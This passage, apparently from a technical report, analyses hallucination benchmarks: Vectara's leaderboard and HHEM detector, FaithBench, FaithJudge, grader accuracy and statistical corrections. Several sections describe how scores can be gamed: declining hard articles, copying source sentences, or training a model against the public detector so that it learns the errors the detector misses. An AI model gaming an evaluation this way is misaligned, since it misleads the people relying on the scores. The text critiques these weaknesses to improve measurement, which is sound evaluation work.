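The probes were much easier than the misleading questions for GPT-5 but harder for the Llama models. The rates aren't directly comparable because the prompts, scoring and question selection differ, but the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B is about 7 points on one test and 43 on the other. A low rate on RIKER is therefore good evidence that a model notices missing records in a large set of similar documents, but much weaker evidence that it will reject a false assumption about something the document discusses.

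## Vectara's leaderboard: summaries graded by a detector

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* tests models on summaries, whereas RIKER and the other tests described so far use questions. Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, started the leaderboard in November 2023, and it is the most widely cited ranking of its kind. Vectara can test new models soon after their release because a detector does all the grading and nobody has to write questions or confirm that answers are missing. By 2025 it had tested more than 130 models.

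### From an article to a percentage

In the current version, which dates from November 2025, Vectara puts every model through the same steps:

1. It gives the model an article and asks for a concise summary. The prompt tells the model to use only the article, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary within 20% of the article's length.
2. Vectara's detector, HHEM, compares the summary with the article and produces a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported).
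3. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5.
4. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated summaries divided by the number of articles the model summarised.

If the article were the passage about the Halden Bridge, a summary saying that the county closed the bridge to lorries in 1974 should score close to 1, and one saying that the county closed it to all traffic should score close to 0. Each summary gets a single label, so a summary with ten invented facts counts the same as one with a single wrong word.

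### The detector and the company that sells it

HHEM stands for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, after Simon Mark Hughes, who led the work on the first version. The free version is tiny by current standards, with 110 million parameters, and takes about 1.5 seconds to check 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. Vectara's *HHEM v2* argues that judge models are slow, expensive and often inaccurate. The company has also warned of an "echo chamber" when one language model grades another.

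The model card for *HHEM-2.1-Open*, the free version of Vectara's detector, has examples of what HHEM should flag. If the source states that the capital of France is Berlin and the summary states that it is Paris, HHEM gives the summary 0.01. If the source is "I am in California" and the summary is "I am in United States", Vectara considers the summary consistent, and HHEM gives it 0.65. But a reader has to know that California is in the United States, so the summary is out-dependent under Ding and colleagues' definitions. The leaderboard's detector accepts at least some statements that rely on outside knowledge, even though the leaderboard's prompt forbids models to use their own.

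Vectara named the main training data for the first version, HHEM-1.0. It trained a Microsoft language model on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, then on three more datasets, FEVER, Vitamin C and PAWS. Much less is public about the later versions. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, written largely by Vectara staff, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) say that the training details of HHEM-2.1-Open are confidential, except that the data included RAGTruth. Many hallucinations in RAGTruth are reportedly unmarked, so a detector trained on it could learn to miss similar ones.

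The current leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, which Vectara offers only through its paid platform. The company also sells a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both products at the end of its post launching the new leaderboard. In April 2025, Vectara ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fourth, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. These commercial interests are a good reason to want outside checks, though they don't show that the scores are biased, and Vectara's staff have published evidence of their detector's weaknesses.

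### Two sets of articles

| | 2023 set | November 2025 set |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | Over 7,700 |
| Length | Median of 217 words | About 50 to 24,000 words (up to 32,000 tokens) |
| Subjects | Mostly news | Ten fields, including law, medicine and finance |
| Limit on summary length | None, except "concise" | 20% of the article |
| Detector | HHEM-1.0, then HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
| Articles public? | Yes | No |

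Vectara replaced its first set of articles because the best models had nearly equal rates. In August 2025, the top six models had rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. On 1,000 articles, a rate of 0.7% means about seven hallucinated summaries, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The rates of all top ten models in the April 2025 table fall inside that interval. With 7,700 articles, a rate of 3.3% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

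More articles reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct errors in the detector. Results from the 2023 set show how much the choice of detector matters. The table compares the rates Vectara published in November 2023, using HHEM-1.0, with those it published in April 2025, using HHEM-2.1.

| Model | Average summary length (words) | November 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
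| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 | 5.6% | 11.3% |

The average summary lengths are identical in both tables, so Vectara almost certainly graded the same summaries with both detectors. The first detector flagged hallucinations in Llama 2 7B's summaries less than twice as often as in GPT-4's, while the second flagged them over six times as often.

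The later figures are probably closer to the truth, partly because HHEM-1.0 could take in only 512 tokens for the article and summary combined. A quarter of the articles had more than 424 words, or roughly 550 tokens, which was too long to fit even without a summary. But HHEM-2.1 also makes many mistakes. By Vectara's own figures, its free version caught only 32% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth.

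It is unclear which version of HHEM graded the 2025 table. Vectara's GitHub page names the commercial HHEM-2.1, but Tamber and colleagues say the leaderboard relied on the free version.

### Results at the launch

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate on the new articles, at 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released just before the launch and far more capable on most other tests, had a rate of 13.6%. Vectara reported rates above 10% for several other reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. These results are from the launch, and Vectara has updated the table since, including in May 2026.

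The lowest hallucination rate on the new set was more than five times the lowest on the old one. Vectara attributes the increase to longer and harder articles, and within the new set it found higher rates for longer articles and for more complex ones. But it changed the prompt and the detector at the same time as the articles. To separate these effects, Vectara could grade the old summaries with HHEM-2.3.

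### What the answer rate adds

Models sometimes decline to summarise an article. Vectara excludes these refusals from the hallucination rate and reports an *answer rate*, the share of articles the model summarised. This is roughly 100% minus the non-response rate, because nearly all the articles should be possible to summarise.

Leaving refusals out of the hallucination rate can make a model look more faithful than it is. Suppose a model hallucinates on 2% of 900 easy articles and 30% of 100 hard ones. If it summarises them all, it produces 18 + 30 = 48 hallucinated summaries, a rate of 4.8%. If it declines the hard ones, its rate falls to 18 / 900, or 2%, even though its summaries of the easy articles are no more faithful than before. The refusals show up only in its answer rate, which drops to 90%.

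Vectara gives the same warning and says this is why the answer rate matters. Its launch chart of the 25 best models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. That cut-off limits the problem but doesn't remove it. If a model with a reported hallucination rate of 3.3% and an answer rate of 95% would have hallucinated on every article it declined, which is the worst case, its rate over all the articles would be 8.1%.

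In the August 2025 table for the old set, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1%, close to the top, but an answer rate of only 89.5%. The same worst-case calculation gives it 11.5%. Its true rate was probably much lower, because many refusals on the old set had little to do with difficulty. Vectara says some harmless articles contained words that triggered developers' content filters.

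For the old set, Vectara describes a fairer method, in which it calculated the rates only from the 831 of the 1,000 articles that every model summarised. A model couldn't then improve its rank by declining hard articles, because Vectara would drop them for every model. But the April 2025 table doesn't fit this description, because it includes rates of 0.9% and 1.5%, and no whole number of summaries out of 831 rounds to either. By then, Vectara had probably switched to grading each model on whichever articles it summarised, as it does now.

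The rule for recognising a refusal has changed too. In the 2023 version, any reply of five words or fewer counted as a refusal. Vectara would have sent a longer refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't summarise this passage", to HHEM for grading as a summary. HHEM could have flagged it, since nothing in the article supports it. The new prompt gives models a set seven-word sentence to use when they can't summarise a text, which the old rule would have missed.

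### Longer summaries have more room for error

One unsupported statement is enough to make a summary hallucinated, so longer summaries are at a disadvantage. If each sentence has an independent chance $e$ of containing an error, the chance that a summary of $s$ sentences contains at least one is

$$1-(1-e)^s.$$

With $e$ = 1%, a detector that made no mistakes would flag 3.0% of 3-sentence summaries and 9.6% of 10-sentence ones. A model that writes the longer summaries would appear to hallucinate about three times as often, even though its sentences are equally reliable.

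The new set allows large differences in summary length. A 50-word article allows a summary of only 10 words, while a 5,000-word article allows 1,000 words, or about 50 sentences. At the same 1% chance of error per sentence, 39.5% of 50-sentence summaries would contain at least one error. The higher hallucination rates that Vectara found for long articles could therefore come partly from longer summaries, even if models make no more errors per sentence.

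Length might also explain some of the poor results for reasoning models, if they write more. The lengths that Vectara published in April 2025 allow a rough check. If a model's rate is $h$ and its summaries average $L$ words, its expected rate at 75 words is about

$$1-(1-h)^{75/L}.$$

The table applies this to four pairs of models. The second model in each pair reasons before it answers.

| Model | Average length (words) | Reported rate | Expected rate at 75 words |
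|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1 | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 77.7 | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.9 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 201.5 | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.8 | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 99.9 | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Accounting for summary length lowers the rate for Alibaba's QwQ from over five times that of Qwen 2.5 to about twice. Length explains almost none of the difference between R1 and V3, since R1 wrote shorter summaries, or between o3 and GPT-4o, whose summaries were equally long. Claude's rate barely changed when it reasoned. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, had one of the lowest rates in the table, at 0.8%.

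The old results therefore don't support a general rule that reasoning increases hallucination in summaries. Other changes in training can have a similar effect. A March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 8.0%, twice that of the original.

On the new set, length alone could explain the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only if Gemini 3 Pro's summaries were more than four times as long. The 20% limit allows that large a difference in length on long articles. The leaderboard includes average summary length, so readers can repeat the calculation for any two models.

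Another possible cause is that reasoning models, because they are trained to work things out, draw more conclusions from what they read, even though the prompt forbids it. In GPT-5's summaries, Ding and colleagues found more disputed sentences than clear hallucinations. A detector that flagged many of the disputed sentences would give GPT-5 a high hallucination rate, even though some readers would accept those sentences as reasonable paraphrases. Testing this would require reading a sample of the flagged summaries.

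### Does summarising predict how well a model answers questions?

Vectara presents the leaderboard as a guide to question answering. Its *Cut the Bull… Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* argues that a model in a RAG system acts as a "reader" that answers the user by summarising the search results. A model's accuracy as a summariser should therefore show how accurate the system will be when the search works. The old prompt also described the task as question answering, with the model as a chatbot and the request for a summary as the user's question.

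The argument is partly right, because both tasks require a model to stick to the text it was given. But a summary can leave out details that the model has trouble interpreting. For example, it can describe the Halden Bridge's three steel arches and omit whether the county closed the bridge to lorries or to all traffic. A model that has to answer "Which vehicles did the county ban in 1974?" must address that detail.

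Tamber and colleagues published separate results for summaries and for answers to questions about supplied passages, both graded by a judge model. Across their 12 models, the numbers of hallucinated summaries and hallucinated answers correlate at about 0.74. A model's summaries are thus a fair guide to its answers, but they can mislead in individual cases. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Small hallucinated in almost the same number of summaries (14 and 15 of 150), but Gemini hallucinated in only 1 of 139 answers and Mistral in 14.

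They also tested descriptions of businesses written from structured data, such as opening hours and ratings. Here Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 77 of 150 responses, compared with 19 of 150 summaries. (Tamber and colleagues left out source texts on which none of the models in the original RAGTruth study had hallucinated, so ordinary rates would probably be lower.)

Summaries are a much worse guide to how a model handles unanswerable questions. A model writing a summary isn't asked who designed the Halden Bridge, so it never has to notice that the document doesn't name the designer. Six models that appear in both Vectara's April 2025 table and Mazur's results show how different the two tests are.

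| Model | Hallucinated summaries (Vectara) | Confabulation rate on misleading questions (Mazur) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high setting) | 0.8% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.0% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Gemma 3 27B came last in Mazur's ranking, but its summaries were better than average. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst summaries of these six but confabulated less than V3. Summary scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model that needs to indicate when a contract doesn't cover a point.

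Vectara also called summarisation "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". That claim is too strong, because the leaderboard measures faithfulness, not factuality.

### Copying the article

A program that copied two sentences from each article would have a hallucination rate close to zero. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this and regard a summary's quality as largely separate from its faithfulness. They argue that the test is still informative because models continue to hallucinate when they summarise.

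Their reply holds as long as developers don't train models to do well on the leaderboard, since copying would be an easy way to improve a score. The 20% limit in the new prompt prevents a model from reproducing the whole article but not from copying sentences out of it. Very vague summaries also carry little risk of being marked unfaithful. For example, "The text describes a bridge" is faithful to the Halden Bridge passage but useless to almost everyone.

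A low rate could therefore mean that a model interprets the article accurately or that it stays close to the original wording, and Vectara's published measures don't distinguish between the two. Vectara could easily add the share of each summary's phrases that appear word for word in the article. Average length helps a little, because an unusually short summary has probably left things out. But short summaries can also contain hallucinations. In the April 2025 table, Google's old Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words per summary and had a rate of 18.3%.

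### Private articles and a private detector

The 2023 articles came mainly from a public collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and Vectara published them alongside the models' summaries. A developer could have trained a model on those exact articles. Vectara now keeps its articles private to prevent this, but the model card for HHEM still says that all the leaderboard's data is open source.

Developers can train a model to score well on the detector even though the leaderboard's articles are private. Anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open, have a model summarise thousands of other articles, and reward it for high scores. The model might become more faithful, or it might learn to make the kinds of error that HHEM-2.1-Open misses. If HHEM-2.3 misses similar errors, the model's rank would improve in either case.

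Secrecy also makes the leaderboard harder to check. When the old articles and summaries were public, anyone could compare a summary with its source and decide whether Vectara's detector had graded it correctly. FaithBench, the hand-labelled collection that provides some of the best evidence about HHEM's errors, took its articles from the old leaderboard. For the new one, outsiders have neither the articles nor free access to the detector, so they can't tell, for example, how many of Gemini 3 Pro's flagged summaries contain real hallucinations.

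Each year, Vectara could release a few hundred randomly chosen articles, with their summaries and HHEM's scores, and replace them with new articles. This would keep most of the protection while letting people label the released summaries by hand and estimate how often the detector is wrong on the articles that determine the current ranking.

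## Testing the graders: FaithBench and FaithJudge

Bao and colleagues, about half of whom worked at Vectara, built FaithBench by having people label several hundred summaries from Vectara's first leaderboard. Vectara's detector does poorly on FaithBench.

### Summaries that divided the graders

Checking by hand is slow, so Bao and colleagues concentrated on summaries that automatic graders disagreed about. They took ten models from eight families, mostly small and cheap, that had all summarised the same passages for the leaderboard. They graded the summaries with three detectors (Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open) and two judge models (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo). They kept a passage only if the graders disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries, which left 115 passages.

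After a trial run, Bao and colleagues removed passages that contradicted themselves, contained stray captions or advertisements, or used European sports terms that the annotators didn't know. The final set has 75 passages and 750 summaries. They gave the number of summaries as 660 in their October 2024 preprint, but as 750 in the version published in April 2025. The results that Tamber and colleagues later reported for FaithBench also add up to 750.

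Some of the leaderboard's passages are likely to mislead a model. One describes both "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and *Hourglass*, an album by the singer James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed Disclosure's song on Taylor's album.

### Four labels

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the summaries, with two or three people reading each one. They selected any words that the passage didn't support and gave them one of three labels. A summary with nothing marked counted as *consistent*.

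| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Readers could disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. |
| Benign | An addition that a reader would accept, because it is common knowledge or a sensible inference | Tesla's Model S costs $79,000. | Tesla makes the Model S. |
| Unwanted | A contradiction, or an addition that is neither supported nor true | Penguins can't fly. | No birds can fly. |

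Each summary then received the worst label that any annotator had given to any part of it. Unwanted was the worst label, followed by questionable and then benign.

Some models' results depend heavily on whether benign additions count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, tying for third best among the ten models. When questionable and benign additions also counted, its rate rose to 82.7% and it fell to seventh.

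### How far the annotators agreed

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance. If $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from random labelling, then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely only on data with an alpha above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between about 0.67 and 0.8.

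Alpha was 0.749 (0.748 in the preprint) for the two clear classes, consistent and unwanted, and 0.679 with benign as a third class. It was 0.582 with questionable as the third class and benign merged into consistent, so even specialists don't agree well about borderline cases.

These figures also come after discussion. The annotators first worked alone, and alpha was as low as 0 in that round. They then met to resolve disagreements, but were told to keep their judgments if they were confident. Bao and colleagues think the low early figures show that experienced people miss hallucinations. That seems right, because someone who overlooked an error will usually accept it once a colleague points it out. It also means that a single careful reader would be a poor standard for judging a grader.

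A grader can therefore lose points on FaithBench for a verdict that another group of annotators would have accepted. Tamber and colleagues also report noticing several wrong labels when they used the set.

### Why detectors scored close to 50%

The best grader reached a balanced accuracy of 58% in the preprint. Bao and colleagues tested more graders for the published version, and the best score rose to 62.3%. They counted summaries labeled unwanted or questionable as hallucinated, and those labeled benign or consistent as faithful.

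| Grader | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o (checks each claim separately) | 62.3% |
| o1-mini | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 (Vectara's commercial version) | 55.3% |
| MiniCheck-Deberta | 55.2% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% |

Most of the detectors' errors were missed hallucinations. Bao and colleagues analysed the errors of 13 detectors, and for nine of them, more than 70% of the errors came from judging a summary with unwanted hallucinations to be consistent.

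Even the best score may be partly due to luck. RAGAS fell to 50% when Bao and colleagues checked its verdicts sentence by sentence, which suggests that it often flagged a bad summary without finding the bad sentence. (They counted any sentence that RAGAS skipped as passed, so its score may be too low.)

Scores near 50% result largely from how the passages were chosen, so they are much less alarming than they look. Suppose two detectors grade 1,000 summaries. Both are right on 900, and they disagree on the other 100. If detector A is right on 60 of those and B on the other 40, their accuracies are 96% and 94% on the full set but 60% and 40% on the disputed summaries.

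The same holds for balanced accuracy. Exactly one detector flags each hallucinated summary in the disputed set, so the two detectors' sensitivities add up to 100%. Their specificities do too, so their balanced accuracies must average 50%, however good the detectors are. With five graders and some undisputed summaries, this result isn't exact, but selecting mostly disputed summaries still lowers the graders' scores. Graders that weren't used in the selection, such as o1-mini, are less affected, though many of the same summaries are probably hard for them too.

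The models' hallucination rates on FaithBench are unrepresentative for the same reason. GPT-4o had unwanted hallucinations in 40% of its summaries there, but its hallucination rate on the leaderboard's articles was 1.5% in Vectara's April 2025 table. The detector's mistakes can't plausibly explain all of that gap.

FaithBench could make detectors look more accurate than they are, because it underrepresents errors that every grader misses. If all five graders passed a hallucinated summary, it didn't count as disputed. Bao and colleagues assumed that software can reliably catch the hallucinations that graders agree on, but they didn't test this by labelling a random sample of undisputed summaries.

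### RAGTruth and three other collections

To see how graders do on more ordinary material, Tamber and colleagues tested them on four collections of hand-labelled summaries, including FaithBench, AggreFact and part of TofuEval. AggreFact contains summaries by systems that predate ChatGPT, and the TofuEval part consists of meeting summaries.

The fourth was RAGTruth, which has labelled responses from six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The models summarised articles, answered questions about supplied passages, and described businesses from structured data. Annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it, even if the text was true. A response counts as hallucinated if annotators marked any part of it. Tamber and colleagues used only the summaries in this comparison.

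The table gives balanced accuracy for graders that read the whole summary at once. Each judge model has the better of two prompts.

| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (high setting) | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3% | 81.6% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
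| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |

No method averaged as much as 78%. But a quarter of that average comes from FaithBench, and without it GPT-4o's average is 82.4%. A good judge model of early 2025 therefore had a balanced accuracy of roughly 80% to 85% on summaries that nobody had chosen for difficulty. HHEM-2.1-Open averaged 70.1% on the same three collections, and on RAGTruth it did worse than most, although its developers had trained it on other examples from that collection. (It did beat several larger graders that are not shown.)

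Even the 85% on RAGTruth is uncertain, because of the unmarked hallucinations reported in that collection.

Splitting a summary into claims and checking each one gave mixed results. On FaithBench, it raised the score of the detector HHEM-2.1-Open from 52.6% to 66.7%. On TofuEval, it lowered that detector's score from 69.4% to 60.9%, and it also lowered GPT-4o's average across the four collections. One reason may be that each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm.

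Scores also depend on how researchers treat borderline labels. With essentially the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.2% on FaithBench in the original paper and 62.5% in the test by Tamber and colleagues. Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable summaries, and they used the worst label that a majority of annotators supported instead of the worst label any annotator gave. These choices probably account for most of the 6-point difference.

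### Showing the judge other summaries of the same article

Several models often make the same mistake about an article. If one model puts Disclosure's song on James Taylor's album, another may well do so too. Tamber and colleagues used this to build FaithJudge, which shows a judge model how people marked other summaries of the same article. For each new summary, the judge receives:

- the article,
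- other models' summaries of it, and
- the annotators' marks on those summaries, with their labels and the related parts of the article.

The judge then labels the new summary as hallucinated or not. To test the method on FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues gave the judge nine of the ten annotated summaries of each article and had it grade the tenth.

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for o3-mini without the annotated examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with the examples, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 61%, so a small judge doesn't seem able to use them. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. A majority vote among several judges didn't beat o3-mini alone.

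The figure of 84.0% covers only the clear cases. The full set of verdicts looks like this:

| Human label | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 |

The original paper counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as faithful. Counted that way, the same verdicts have a balanced accuracy of 78.2%. This is still far above the 62.3% of the best grader in that paper, although the labels aren't exactly the same.

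Tamber and colleagues illustrate the method with a summary by xAI's Grok 3 of a news story about an explosion at a chemical plant in China. The story calls the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary leaves out "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged this change, which a reader in a hurry would probably miss. It also flagged the statement that the plant was relocated from Xiamen, on the grounds that the plant had only been planned for that city. That objection is weak, since the story says that the local government decided "to relocate the factory", but the first one is enough to support the overall verdict.

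FaithJudge can't grade summaries of a new article unless people first annotate some summaries of it. Without those annotations, it is a judge model with a long prompt, and the relevant accuracy is the one measured without examples. A company checking answers about its own contracts therefore can't use FaithJudge's 84% as an estimate. The method suits a fixed benchmark, where people annotate summaries of each article once and the judge uses those annotations to grade every new model. Mazur's benchmark reuses its human checks in a similar way, but FaithJudge still has to interpret each summary.

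Part of the improvement may also come from the judge learning the annotators' habits. Whether "almost 3 hours" is an acceptable paraphrase of 2 hours 45 minutes is partly a convention, and the examples show the judge which convention the annotators followed for that article. This makes FaithJudge agree more often with these annotators, but not necessarily with other readers.

Tamber and colleagues also tried the method on RAGTruth, with o3-mini as the judge. In this test, the judge "without examples" used the prompt that Jacovi and colleagues developed for FACTS Grounding.

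| RAGTruth task | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| Answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Descriptions from data | 75.1% | 85.1% |

The annotated examples help least where the judge already did well. In question answering, the task closest to what most RAG users want, the gain was under 4 points.

### Sixteen inverted pairs or five

A grader can make many mistakes and still put models in the right order. One way to check the order is to count *inversions*, the pairs of models that the grader ranks in the opposite order from the human labels. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a random ranking would invert about 22 of them.

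Tamber and colleagues compared rankings with the human labels, counting all three kinds of hallucination, and found 16 inversions for Vectara's leaderboard and 6 for FaithJudge. But Bao and colleagues had reported that the leaderboard's ranking and FaithBench's "generally align well". The rankings in Bao and colleagues' published paper contain only 5 inversions on the same basis, so the two papers differ in their results as well as their wording.

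Neither paper explains the difference, but the leaderboard could have changed, since Vectara kept updating it. The human ranking could also have changed, because Tamber and colleagues required a majority for a label while Bao and colleagues used the worst label from any annotator. Ignoring ties, these changes together must have reordered at least 11 pairs for the number of inversions to go from 5 to 16.

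Small changes in labeling can change the human ranking. Each model has only 75 summaries, and in the original paper nine of the 45 pairs of models differ by three summaries or fewer. The majority rule raised the number of fully consistent summaries from about 175 to 203, an average of nearly three per model. That could reverse the order of several close pairs without any real change in which models are more faithful.

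The comparison also favours FaithJudge, which graded the same summaries as the annotators and saw their marks on the other nine summaries. Vectara's ranking covers the whole leaderboard, most of which FaithBench leaves out. Even a perfect detector could produce some inversions, because a model that does well on ordinary articles may do badly on hard ones. The 16 inversions are a reason to distrust small differences on the leaderboard, but they don't measure how many of its rankings are wrong.

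### Correcting a measured rate

The first section gave a formula for the rate that a grader reports, on average, when a model's true hallucination rate is $h$. With $m$ for the measured rate, it is

$$m = h \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-h)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term is the share of responses that are hallucinated and flagged, and the second is the share that are faithful but flagged.

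On FaithBench's clear cases, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries, a sensitivity of 81.3%, and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones, a specificity of 86.7%. A model with a true rate of 2% would then get a measured rate of

$$0.02 \times 0.813 + 0.98 \times 0.133 = 14.7\%,$$

and a model with a true rate of 10% would get 20.1%. The second model hallucinates five times as often, but its measured rate is less than 1.4 times as high.

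Solving for $h$ gives the correction:

$$h = \frac{m - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, is the fraction of the true difference between two models that remains in the grader's results. With FaithJudge it is 0.68, so a true gap of 8 points appears as 5.4. With a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, the same gap would appear as 2 points. At 50%, the measured gap would be zero, and no correction could recover the true one.

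Tamber and colleagues say that FaithJudge tends to report too few hallucinations, most visibly for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen. The formula suggests that whether it undercounts depends on how often a model hallucinates. With these error rates, the measured rate is too low when the true rate is above about 42%, as it is for those three models on FaithBench, and too high when the true rate is below that. The same grader can therefore undercount hallucinations on a hard test set and overcount them on an easy one.

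If the error rates are the same for every model, the correction can fix the size of the gaps between models but never changes their order, because $m$ always rises with $h$ for any grader better than chance. Models end up in the wrong order because of luck, or because the grader is more lenient with some models' writing than with others'.

### Why FaithBench's error rates can't correct a leaderboard

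FaithJudge's sensitivity of 81.3% and specificity of 86.7% can't be used to correct every published hallucination rate. At that specificity, even a model that never hallucinates would have a measured rate of 13.3%. But on the leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues run with FaithJudge, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a rate of 6.26%, which the correction would turn into about −10%.

FaithJudge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on the leaderboard's responses than on FaithBench's consistent summaries. This is plausible because only about one in seven of the leaderboard's sources come from FaithBench, and the rest are from RAGTruth. FaithBench's consistent summaries usually come from passages that confused several graders, while a faithful answer to a plain question in RAGTruth may copy a sentence from the source.

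The same problem arises for Vectara's detector. By Vectara's figures, HHEM-2.1-Open caught 32% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth and had a balanced accuracy of 64.4%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful summaries, so at that error rate even a model that never hallucinated would have a measured hallucination rate of about 3%. In Vectara's April 2025 table, o3-mini had a rate of 0.8%, so the detector must have raised fewer false alarms on those articles. The share of hallucinated summaries it caught there is unknown. If that share was also 32% and every flag was correct, o3-mini's true rate was 2.5%, about three times the published one.

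Sampling error in the labelled data adds more uncertainty. The specificity of 86.7% is based on 203 summaries, so its 95% margin is nearly 5 points on either side. Even if all the other figures were exact, a measured rate of 14.7% would therefore be consistent with any true rate from zero to about 8%.

A better correction uses hand-labelled responses from the benchmark itself. Since hallucinations are rare, people should sample the flagged and passed responses separately. If $P$ is the share of flagged responses that are really hallucinated and $Q$ is the share of passed responses that are, then

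$$h = mP + (1-m)Q.$$

For example, if the measured rate is 3.3%, and people confirm 80% of the flagged summaries and find hallucinations in 2% of the passed ones, the true rate is about 4.6%. Most of the checking has to go into the passed summaries, because an error of 1 point in $Q$ changes the result by almost 1 point. Correcting the ranking would also require repeating this for each model.

### Graders and newer models

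Human labels apply to particular responses, so they become outdated as the models that wrote those responses do. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) shows this difficulty. It tests whether 46 measures of a model's own uncertainty reveal its hallucinations, which would avoid the need for a separate grader. These measures include the probability the model gave to the words it wrote and how much its answers to the same question vary over several attempts.

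The study uses RAGTruth to test faithfulness to a document, so that part covers only Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, because new answers from current models would have had no human labels. RAGTruth doesn't include the models' probabilities, so the researchers recovered them by feeding the old answers back through the models. Across RAGTruth and three tests of general knowledge, the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and varied from model to model. At least among small models from 2023, a model can therefore be confident in a statement that its document doesn't support.

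FaithJudge partly avoids this problem by using labels on old summaries to grade new ones. Tamber and colleagues applied it to many models released in 2025. The rates below cover summaries, answers and descriptions written from data.

| Model | Hallucination rate (FaithJudge) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
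| o3-mini (high setting) | 12.5% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |

These rates include responses that fail to do the task, such as a summary with no real content. Unlike on Vectara's leaderboard, a model can't improve its score here by declining the task, but a cautious model may look less faithful than it is.

The ranking differs from Vectara's in places. In the April 2025 table, o3-mini had one of the lowest rates and the original R1 had 14.3%, but here the newer R1 ranks above o3-mini. DeepSeek's update, the extra tasks and the change of grader could all have contributed.

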